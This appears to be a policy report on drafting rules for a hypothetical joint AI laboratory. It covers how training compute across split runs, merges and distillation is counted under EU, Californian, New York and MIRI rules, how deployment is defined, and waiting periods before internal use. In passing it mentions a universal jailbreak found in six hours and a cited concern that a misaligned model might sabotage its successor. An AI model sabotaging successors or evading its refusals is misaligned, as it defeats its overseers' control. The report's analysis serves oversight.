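Each run or dataset counts toward the total once, even if the final model derives from it in more than one way. Suppose two teams take the same base model, trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, each train their copy for another 1.5 × 10^26, and then average the two sets of weights. Someone who adds the totals for the two copies gets 1.5 × 10^27 and declares a breach. The correct figure is 9 × 10^26, because the base training happened only once.

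The formula has no time limit. Weights retain the effects of earlier training, so a rule that stopped counting training after two years would give the laboratory a reason to wait. A time limit makes more sense for control and purpose, where the connection between two projects weakens over time.

The total is an estimate, and the rule should say who bears the error. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. One multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The other, for common designs of language model, estimates training compute as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred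 thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of peak, would need about 174 days to do it. An auditor with the records for both methods can check one against the other.

The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% either way. That is reasonable for deciding who has to file a notification, but under a prohibition it would let a team report 9 × 10^26 for a run that used 1.17 × 10^27. A halt should require the top of the estimated range to stay under the limit. It should also define an operation. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, while MIRI's draft agreement uses the higher of the raw total and the equivalent in 16-bit operations.

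### How AI rules add up training

The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to "cumulative" training compute. The Commission's guidelines set out the interpretation on which it will base enforcement, though they do not bind the courts. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever the developer or someone acting for it later does to the model, even after release, is treated as part of the same model. Splitting one training programme into three runs would therefore not reduce the compute counted towards the threshold.

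The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any merged or reused weights and to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The developer can leave out evaluations, experiments that only taught its staff something, and the training of teacher models (so θ is zero in the formula). It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so it could apparently reduce its total by publishing a dataset before training on it.

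By contrast, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to reach this level only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

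This test determines who must do the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has become dangerous. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The addition is 31% of the original, so under the indicative test the second company is not a provider. Yet the model's total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, and neither company clearly owes the duties that come with crossing it. The Commission assesses cases individually and could still step in.

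It has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

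In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its law in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as nearly verbatim from California's. Both laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Neither sets a minimum size for a modification or a period after which earlier training stops counting. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP in a single run therefore does not show whether these laws cover them.

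New York's first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Legislators removed that provision when they aligned the text with California's.

Companies may still be able to avoid the rule by splitting training between them. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to an unaffiliated company, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The model then exceeds the threshold, but on one reading neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer.

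MIRI's draft agreement sets much stricter compute limits but counts compute more loosely. It requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and prohibits training runs above 10^24 and post-training runs above 10^23. The articles that define and impose these limits apply them to each run, with no rule for adding runs together. Under a literal reading, a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then give it five rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 each, for a total of 1.35 × 10^24.

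The draft has other defences against splitting a training run. American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in person, and either side can refuse, so a series of suspicious runs would need their consent each time. Smaller runs need no approval, but the draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it forbids states from breaking up clusters to escape this requirement. MIRI estimates that a cluster equal to 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. These protections depend on inspectors noticing a pattern, and a sentence in the draft that added the runs together would give them a clear ground for refusal.

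| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | How later training counts | Teacher's compute | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer's own work: all added. Others' work: one-third test | Left out | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer's later modifications added | No provision | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Provision removed | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
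| MIRI draft | 10^22 monitored, 10^24 banned, 10^23 for post-training | Each run judged alone | No provision | Proposal |

### Four updates to one base model

Suppose the board of the invented laboratory adopts the one-third test for its halt, so that an update counts only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the model it updates. The laboratory trains a base model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, then updates it four times, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP each time.

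| Step | Compute added (10^26 FLOP) | Share of base model | Share of model being updated | Lineage total (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 | – | – | 6.0 |
| Update 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 7.5 |
| Update 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 20% | 9.0 |
| Update 3 | 1.5 | 25% | 17% | 10.5 |
| Update 4 | 1.5 | 25% | 14% | 12.0 |

Every update passes the one-third test, and the final model has used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in total. The lineage crosses the limit during the third update, when 10^26 of that update's 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP have been used. An auditor keeping a running total could stop the run at that point.

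If the drafter measures each update against the model it starts from, the test weakens with each update. In the example, the updates stay the same size while their share falls from 25% to 14%. A team could exploit this by making each update larger as the model grows. Eight updates, each just under a third of the model before it, multiply the total almost tenfold. Measuring against the original base removes that compounding but still lets any number of 25% updates through. For the halt, the drafter should drop the fraction and have the board compare the total for the whole lineage with 10^27.

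### Where a simple sum falls short

Some techniques produce a stronger model without adding much to the total training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models, model expansion, and the use of more compute when the model answers. They wrote while the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was still in force, and they try to quantify each remedy.

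One proposal would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one step or in aggregate. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. The proposal treats a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that an evaluator can reliably distinguish from noise. That fall requires about 14.4% more compute, since 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144. The floor also spares regulators from tracking tens of thousands of small modifications to public models.

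Under this proposal, all four updates in the example would count. But the floor is based on pre-training loss, which can miss gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 probably took under 10% more training than GPT-4o, so a 15% floor could have ignored it. A joint laboratory has few frontier models, so it can use a much lower floor. If jobs under 10^23 FLOP did not count, a team would need more than a thousand of them to add 10^26 uncounted FLOP to a model, and those jobs would appear in the job logs.

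For reused models, they propose either covering the new model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold by a factor of about ten. Either rule would cover a student distilled for 2 × 10^26 FLOP from a teacher trained with 1.2 × 10^27. Under the lineage formula, the student would cross the limit only if θ were more than two-thirds. The factor of ten is at the high end of the evidence, since one experiment they cite found a saving of 60%, which is a factor of two and a half. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

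The European Commission has since taken the opposite approach and left teacher models out. The drawback of counting them in full is that a small hospital model distilled from a frontier model would itself count as a frontier model, even if it were much weaker. For a halt aimed at new capabilities, the board could set θ at zero for students that score well below the teacher in independent tests and at one for the rest.

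Model expansion means building a larger model around the trained weights of a smaller one. Reported savings range from 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The lineage formula adds the smaller model's training to the new training, so splitting the work between runs doesn't lower the total, but the formula doesn't account for these savings. The proposed remedy is to lower the threshold for expanded models to about half, or to about a fifth for a more cautious rule. For the invented laboratory, those thresholds would be roughly 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

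They would also convert extra compute used to answer queries into equivalent training compute. By their estimate, using a hundred to a thousand times the usual compute per answer is equivalent to about a hundred times more training compute, so a 10^24 model used that heavily would count as a 10^26 model. The conversion rate varies by task, and they concede that the extra cost of every answer may deter developers anyway. This would be a shaky basis for a prohibition, because the same model would be lawful or unlawful depending on how much compute someone used per answer. A capability test handles the problem more directly.

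### An account that auditors can check

Casper and colleagues think a developer should count everything it spends on a model's development, including teacher models and discarded attempts. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported a direct cost of under $6 million that excluded the teacher model used to improve it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers move large parts of a project into the exempt categories.

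Suppose the laboratory trains four candidates of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each and keeps the best. The lineage formula gives 4 × 10^26, while their method gives 1.6 × 10^27. The larger figure better reflects the effort, and choosing the best of four yields a somewhat better model. But counting all four would also penalise a team for restarting a run after a fault, and the four candidates may be no more dangerous than one. The lineage total suits a per-model limit. A halt meant to slow research overall should limit chip-hours separately and count failed attempts toward that limit.

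They would exempt open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the original figures often can't be obtained and anyone can use the material. A developer could abuse this by releasing its own half-trained model and then claiming the exemption for it. They therefore suggest that a regulator might still count anything the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Six months is short when a halt may last a year. The laboratory has its own records, so its rule can count its own releases no matter how old they are.

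They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, provided the developer justifies the exemption in an itemized report that auditors can check. The developer may use reasonable estimates but has to explain them. The remaining principles are to update the thresholds regularly and to set separate triggers for money and for compute, so that a developer who shifts work from machines to paid human data still meets one of them.

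For the halt, the itemised report could be a register with one line per run, giving the starting checkpoint, the resulting checkpoint, the FLOP, the data, and the body that ran it. Anyone could then recompute a model's total. The register would also settle most arguments about double counting, because a run counted twice would have the same entry number both times.

### Ceilings, groups and time windows

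American export law has dealt with split orders for decades. Licence Exception LVS, in section 740.3 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets exporters ship certain goods without a licence if the order is below a set value. It forbids them to split or adjust orders to get under that value. It also limits how much of one category of goods the same recipient can get in a calendar year, to twelve times the limit for a single order. If that limit is $5,000, the recipient can get at most $60,000 worth a year, even if no order was split to avoid the limit.

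An official who enforces the ban on splitting must show that several orders were really one. To enforce the ceiling, the official only has to add up the orders, so it limits the damage even when nobody can prove they were split. The laboratory's rule could do both by forbidding anyone to split a run to stay under a limit and capping the lineage total whatever the reason for the split.

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in many countries receive AI chips with a combined processing score of up to 26.9 million each calendar year without the usual licence, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how the allowance would have worked. The allowance had two visible weaknesses. A buyer could have taken a full allowance in December and another in January,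 and a group could have set up several companies that each claimed one.

A rolling twelve-month period prevents the first trick, but the second requires a rule about ownership. In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company that one or more of them own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It adds their stakes together, so the rule covers a foreign company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The Treasury has long used a similar test for sanctions. The department suspended this affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 during a trade truce with China. The rule is due to return the next day unless the department extends the suspension, so anyone relying on it should check for a later order.

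A 50% ownership test works better for companies than for a joint laboratory. Nine states could each own 11% of a contractor, and none would meet the test even if the contractor did exactly what one of them asked. For joint laboratories, the drafter should look at who directs the work and who holds the weights.

The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set separate limits for single and grouped explosions. The two countries had already agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and they wanted to prevent either side from running a larger test and presenting it as civil engineering. The treaty allows no single peaceful explosion above 150 kilotons. A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it, and the total may never exceed 1,500 kilotons.

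The treaty's definition of a group is unusually exact. Successive explosions must follow within five seconds, and lines of no more than 40 kilometres must connect the sites. The links work as a chain, so two explosions 80 kilometres apart belong to the same group if a third lies midway between them. Training runs form chains in the same way. A fourth update starts from the third, but it still belongs with the base model. The treaty is useful as a model of drafting but less useful as evidence that such rules work, because it took effect in 1990, when both countries had already stopped such explosions.

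The idea that good measurement can justify a higher group limit also applies to AI. A board might allow a larger total for a series of updates if outside evaluators test the model after each one.

European merger law offers a model for cases where the earlier steps were lawful. Under Article 5(2) of the Merger Regulation, two or more deals between the same parties within two years count as a single merger that arises on the date of the last deal. Suppose a company sells three divisions to the same large buyer within two years, each with a turnover of €100 million in the European Union. One of the main tests for review requires more than €250 million, so each sale alone falls short, but together they come to €300 million and the parties must notify them as a single merger.

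Dating the merger from the last deal avoids punishing people for a step that was lawful when they took it. Under the same approach, the first two of the four updates would remain lawful and the third would be the breach. The two-year window is less suitable, because the laboratory could avoid the rule by finishing the training in the twenty-fifth month.

### Proving that someone split the work on purpose

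Banking law shows how much a ban on splitting depends on what a person must know or intend. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, counting together those they know were made for the same person on one business day. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to structure transactions to avoid the report, even if the deposits are spread over several days or banks.

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a payment that large, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks. He bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 at each. A jury convicted him, but in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew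 that structuring, or splitting up transactions to avoid a report, was itself illegal. Proving that he knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it was not enough.

Congress removed that requirement for structuring later the same year, though prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to evade the report. A drafter who writes "no team shall willfully divide a training run" would give engineers the same defence, since they could admit planning the split but deny knowing that the rule forbade it. The wording "for the purpose of keeping any part below the limit" is safer.

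Tax investigators also used the structuring ban against people they should have left alone, seizing money from small shops and restaurants mainly for making repeated deposits under $10,000. A 2017 review by the Treasury's inspector general found that the money in most of the sampled cases came from legal sources, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures by the tax authority. A series of small training runs is similarly weak evidence of evasion, since engineers split training for many ordinary reasons, including hardware faults and new data. The board can apply the lineage total automatically, without assigning blame, and keep the splitting clause and its penalties for cases with documents or testimony about a plan to evade the rule.

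### When the total catches unrelated work

An aggregation rule can also count too much training. Suppose the laboratory trained its 6 × 10^26 FLOP base model three years ago and three teams now use copies of it. One adapts its copy to transcribe medical notes, another to translate legal documents, and the third to check engineering drawings, each with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule that adds "all training descended from the same base model" gives 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP and stops the last team to start. Yet each model took only 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and none includes the other teams' training.

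The lineage formula correctly counts only a model's own ancestors, not the whole family tree, so it allows all three projects. If the teams later merge their weights, the merged model has all three updates among its ancestors, and its total immediately rises to 1.05 × 10^27. The formula would not cover a team that kept the three models separate and built a system to route each task to the right one. That case needs the shared-purpose link, which would require the board to show that the teams planned the system together. A cautious minority might prefer the family-tree rule because it could stop projects without such proof, including a good deal of ordinary work.

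The rule also causes trouble for the old model that the laboratory trained above 10^27 FLOP before the halt. Any further training produces "a model above 10^27", so a literal reading forbids even a tiny update that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. MIRI's draft treats all training on models that predate the agreement as post-training, with its own cap of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main one. The board could borrow that structure and make the allowance cumulative from the date of the vote. A tenth would be too generous here, because o1 needed less than that. One per cent of the limit, or 10^25 FLOP in total for each old model, would leave room for repairs, and tests after each update would check that it was only a repair.

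## Fixing the point at which deployment begins

Even if the invented laboratory trains a model within every limit, it still needs 70 votes before anyone may deploy it. The whole board would agree that a general release counts as deployment. The earlier steps are harder to classify, because a laboratory can split a release into small stages, much as a team might split a training run. Suppose 40 engineers start using a new model to write training code. A month later, the contractor and two members' research agencies get access as trusted partners. Then 2,000 university researchers join a "research preview", and 100,000 members of the public sign up for an open test. At each step the laboratory can say that little has changed since the last one. By the time it asks the board to approve general release, a refusal would take a working tool away from its own engineers and more than 100,000 other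 people.

Companies also have good reasons to release in stages. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how OpenAI gave the public a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses worrying requests about hacking, and allowed such requests only from users vetted under its "Trusted Access" programme. But the separation between stages can fail. Britain's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its refusals. A board that clears a model for a few vetted users should therefore ask what everyone else could get it to do.

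A definition of deployment that begins at external release misses the internal stage, which matters most to a board that wants to control the pace of development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code and launch training runs. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing the weights could, because someone might steal them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might try to sabotage its successor long before any release.

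### Where existing laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act relies on two events. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as the "first making available" of a system or general-purpose model in the Union. Making available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The word "first" works well against staged release because a company's free preview or a deal with one partner can count as placing the model on the market. However, a preview held only outside the Union doesn't count, and a joint laboratory that gives a model to its members' ministries could argue that it is not acting commercially.

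The Act's other event, "putting into service", includes supply "for own use", so it covers some internal deployment. But its definition covers only AI systems, while "placing on the market" also covers general-purpose models. A laboratory could argue that the model its engineers query is not yet a system. Recital 97, which guides interpretation but is not binding, would exempt models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

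The research exclusion adds to the uncertainty. Kwon and Casper point out that Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system reaches the market or enters service. An engineer who uses a model to design its successor is doing research and development but is also putting the model to the company's own use, and the company will prefer the first description. The code of practice for general-purpose models narrows this gap for companies that sign it by requiring them to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". However, it requires detailed capability assessments only for external release, and each company decides for itself when a model's capabilities have changed enough to need reassessment.

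California's SB 53 (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party", but excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys, so it has a reason to describe early customers as evaluators. If 2,000 preview users spend most of their time on their own work and fill in a monthly feedback form, the developer can still argue that it gave them access mainly for the feedback.

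California deals with internal use separately. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how the developer reviews risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The law does not define "extensively". If extent is judged by the number of users, a model used by forty engineers in a company of 4,000 may not qualify, even if they run thousands of copies that write most of the company's code.

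The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". Officials could ask any covered developer for code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper find no enforcement mechanism for systems used only internally.

| Step | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
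| Developer's own engineers use the model | Possibly covered as "own use", unless the research exclusion applies | Not deployment, but large developers have separate duties | Not deployment |
| A trusted partner gets access | Covered if the supply is commercial and in the Union | Deployment, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Deployment if outside the developer's custody |
| Free research preview | Covered on the same conditions | Deployment, unless the developer can show it is mainly evaluation | Deployment if outside the developer's custody |
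| General release | Covered if it includes the Union | Deployment | Deployment |

Copying any of these definitions into the joint laboratory's rules would create a new problem, because the laboratory's owners are also its likely first users. A member government may or may not be a "third party" to a laboratory it partly owns. If it sends twenty officials to work at the laboratory's terminals, they could use the model for national business without the model leaving the developer's custody. The laboratory's rules should explicitly count use by a member, a contractor or seconded staff as deployment.

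### Release, reliance or prior clearance

A drafter can define deployment as starting at a legal event such as general release, which is easy to date and prove because it leaves contracts and announcements. But the developer decides when that event happens and can postpone it while internal use grows. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back public release unless the rule also delays development and internal use. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public for four months when the paper was written.

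Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would reverse the release trigger by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, the models most Anthropic employees could use were on average about 5 points ahead of the public ones on a capability index. The rule would remove that lead and let outsiders see what the company's researchers are using. But it would also reward a company for releasing a powerful model early, perhaps before the safeguards were ready. The drafter would also have to define "publicly released", or a company could satisfy the rule by offering the model at a price nobody would pay.

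A factual threshold depends on what people do with the model. Counting users can understate that use, because one engineer can direct 10,000 copies of the model. Counting outputs would catch that engineer, but may also catch evaluators, who can generate millions of answers in a week of testing. Either count needs an aggregation rule. Otherwise, the laboratory could give 400 people access at each of three partners and stay below a limit of 500 users.

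Reliance on results is a better threshold. People rely on a model when they use its output for something other than learning about that model. A drafter can test a case by asking what would be lost if someone deleted the outputs. An evaluator would lose a measurement, but an engineer would lose working code, so "extended testing" in which engineers keep the code counts as deployment from the first day. Reliance is hard to prove, however, because an auditor has to trace where the outputs went, often months later.

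Under the strictest trigger, nobody may use a model except to test it until the board or an auditor has cleared it. The auditor then has to show only that someone used the model without clearance, and nobody has to identify the day a test became a deployment. This suits the few frontier models a laboratory makes each year, but it would be absurd for every small model that sorts documents, so the rule needs a capability floor.

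Prior clearance also gives power to whoever can withhold it. In the invented laboratory, states with 31 votes can already block a release, and a broader definition of deployment extends their veto to internal use. A waiting period is one compromise, because it forbids use only for a fixed time.

### The waiting periods proposed in 2026

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that companies should use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, calls this a deployment lag and contrasts it with a freeze, under which no model above a set capability may do such work. It rates limits on the share of compute used for AI R&D as similar or slightly better, and describes combining the two approaches as ideal.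 The compute limit slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has longer-term structural benefits.

Amodei proposes a shorter legally required wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models. He wants to distinguish routine automation, such as having a model write code to filter data, from a chain of models that build their successors without human understanding. It is hard to say where between the two a company goes too far, and a waiting period avoids that question by regulating how soon a company may use a model for this work. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

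Lifland gives median estimates of how long such waits might delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
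|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The figures differ mainly because they measure different milestones. A wait holds back each new model, which then starts helping with its successor later, so the delay probably accumulates over the generations. That would explain why a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days. Gould and Bostock say the delay doesn't stretch to years because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement only weakly confirms either.

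The delay also depends on how much of the research AI is doing. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's finding that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the extra compute the company would have bought to supply its more productive researchers. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a waiting period cut the effective labour of people and AI by a fifth, progress in that model would slow by about 12%, since 0.8^0.55 ≈ 0.88. A company short of compute would lose less from a wait than one short of researchers.

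Lifland also generously assumes that a rule starting in January 2027 would delay every incremental improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If companies can improve their models in steps too small to count as significant, the real delay could be close to zero.

### Anna Wang's clause

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) contains the most detailed draft of a waiting period. The draft would ban all use of a covered checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer has filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

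A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can check later, without holding the weights, that the model in use is the one the developer filed. The hash also stops a developer from filing a weak model, waiting, and then substituting a strong one under the same name.

The waiting period runs separately for each checkpoint. Suppose the wait is 60 days and the laboratory files a checkpoint on 1 January and another every week after that. It can use the first from 2 March, the second from 9 March, and so on. After the initial gap, its engineers get a better model every week, but each is 60 days old. The clause therefore makes models available later but just as often, which helps explain why the estimated gains are modest.

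With separate clocks, if the team finds a fault on day 50 and retrains the model slightly to fix it, the wait begins again because the repaired weights have a new hash. Wang notes that a drafter could instead start the clock from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one. That would spare small repairs a new wait, but a developer could then file an early checkpoint and argue that two months of further training had produced something similar. The joint laboratory should keep tying the clock to the exact hash, and let the outside evaluators shorten the second wait for a repair they have tested.

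The developer may continue training a checkpoint while its clock runs. Wang considered blocking that too, but decided against it because developers would then offer fewer checkpoints for testing and the delay would create an overhang of better algorithms. The exception covers only further training of the checkpoint's own weights. If the developer uses the waiting model to write training data for another model, or to grade that model's answers, it is relying on the waiting model's outputs, so the ban should apply. A drafter should say so, since engineers could easily describe both activities as training.

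The clause covers a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This prevents a developer from holding back its strongest checkpoint and immediately using a sibling that scores just under the trigger. The clause also sets an absolute capability floor to leave out harmless models, and penalizes a developer that declares a family exempt and later finds that it was covered. For the laboratory, "family" could mean every model that shares a lineage and any model distilled from that lineage.

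The emergency exception allows the auditor to authorise one named checkpoint for early use, but only to respond to a specific incident. A standards body or the legislature must then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. Wang gives the example of a newly patched model that could counter a harmful model already causing damage. A rival's new product or a general claim that the world needs better defences would not qualify, because neither is a specific incident.

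Compute records could show whether a developer had observed the waiting period. Larsen and Dean propose logs that record the model behind each internal job and any research jobs it launched. If the wait is 60 days, the logs should show a model filed on 3 March being used only in safety tests before 2 May.

A hash identifies only the weights. The laboratory could clear a model that answers questions in a chat window and, the next day, give the same weights a long-term memory, permission to edit code and the power to start training runs. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems as constantly changing in this way, without the fixed versions that customers expect. The filing should therefore list the tools and permissions that evaluators tested, and a major addition should start a new clock.

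### Which model to compare with

A trigger such as "substantially more capable" needs a number and a baseline model. Suppose a laboratory sets the trigger at a gain of 10 points on a capability index, and its last cleared model scored 140. It then improves the model by 4 points at a time.

| Model | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over last cleared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last cleared model | 140 | – | – |
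| Step 1 | 144 | 4 | 4 |
| Step 2 | 148 | 4 | 8 |
| Step 3 | 152 | 4 | 12 |
| Step 4, if step 3 has completed its wait | 156 | 4 | 4 |

If the rule compares each model with its predecessor, no step reaches 10 points, and the laboratory could go from 140 to 200 without waiting. If the rule compares each model with the last cleared model, step 3 is 12 points ahead and has to wait. Gains of this size are realistic. The Claude Sonnet versions in Kaplan's comparison improved by 3 points and then 7, which reach 10 only when added together.

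Wang's clause rightly uses the last model to complete its wait as the baseline, but the drafter has to define what completing a wait means. Once step 3 brings the family under the rule, engineers must also stop using steps 1 and 2, unless those checkpoints have already been on file for the full period. A careful laboratory will therefore file every checkpoint in case the rule later covers it, and keep using the uncovered ones in the meantime. If 60 days on file counts as a completed wait even when engineers used the model throughout, the baseline rises automatically. At one 4-point step a month, the newest model would always be about 8 points above the one filed two months earlier, and the trigger would never operate. Only a model that stayed out of use for the whole period, apart from testing, should become the new baseline.

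Even with that repair, the laboratory can use steps 1 and 2 immediately, so its researchers may work with a model up to 10 points ahead of anything that has waited. Brinton found that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of 5 points. A 10-point trigger would therefore let a company keep much of what it gains from early internal use, and a board that wants a real delay should choose 3 or 4 points. More models would then have to wait, and small errors in the scores would matter more.

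The last cleared model is a better baseline for a standing rule on deployment than the one suggested for the halt, which is the laboratory's best model on the date of the vote. The halt's baseline is simpler and nobody can change it later, but eventually every ordinary model would exceed its score.

### Objections to the clause

Safety researchers have reason to dislike a wait, since they also want to use the newest model. The clause lets them test it, but not use it to write monitoring software or look for faults in other systems. Older models can do most of that work. The small gap that limits the delay also limits the harm to safety work, because a safety team would be using a model only slightly behind the best. A purpose-based exemption could allow more safety work, but capabilities teams could exploit it by labeling their own work as safety.

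The shortest waits may leave too little time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European code of practice as saying that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. That is four weeks, twice Anthropic's trial period and almost three times Wang's starting figure. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them actively evaluating it. Wang expects the necessary time to grow because problems take longer to appear when they arise from many copies working together or over long tasks. A wait of 60 days would give evaluators a reasonable margin.

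The clause gives developers little reason to show evaluators fewer checkpoints. It restricts every checkpoint in a covered family, filed or not, and the restriction ends a set time after filing. A laboratory that files weekly therefore gets newer models than one that files every three months. If filing also stopped training, developers would have a reason to file less often, which is why Wang left training unrestricted.

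Disputes over scores are harder to resolve, since careless testing could make a gain of 12 points look like 9. Lifland and colleagues suggest including private benchmarks in any capability index. Wang's penalty for wrongly declaring a family exempt also helps, provided that it exceeds the value of a few weeks of early use. A drafter could avoid relying on scores by making every model above the floor wait, regardless of its gain. That rule would be harder to game, but it would delay many trivial updates.

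Outside evaluators, rather than the hypothetical laboratory's board, should settle these disputes, because the camp that favors speed would win every ordinary board vote on them. The rule should name the evaluators in advance and treat every new model above the threshold as covered until they have scored it, so that a developer that delays the test only extends its own wait.

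## Defining activities by purpose and limiting research exemptions

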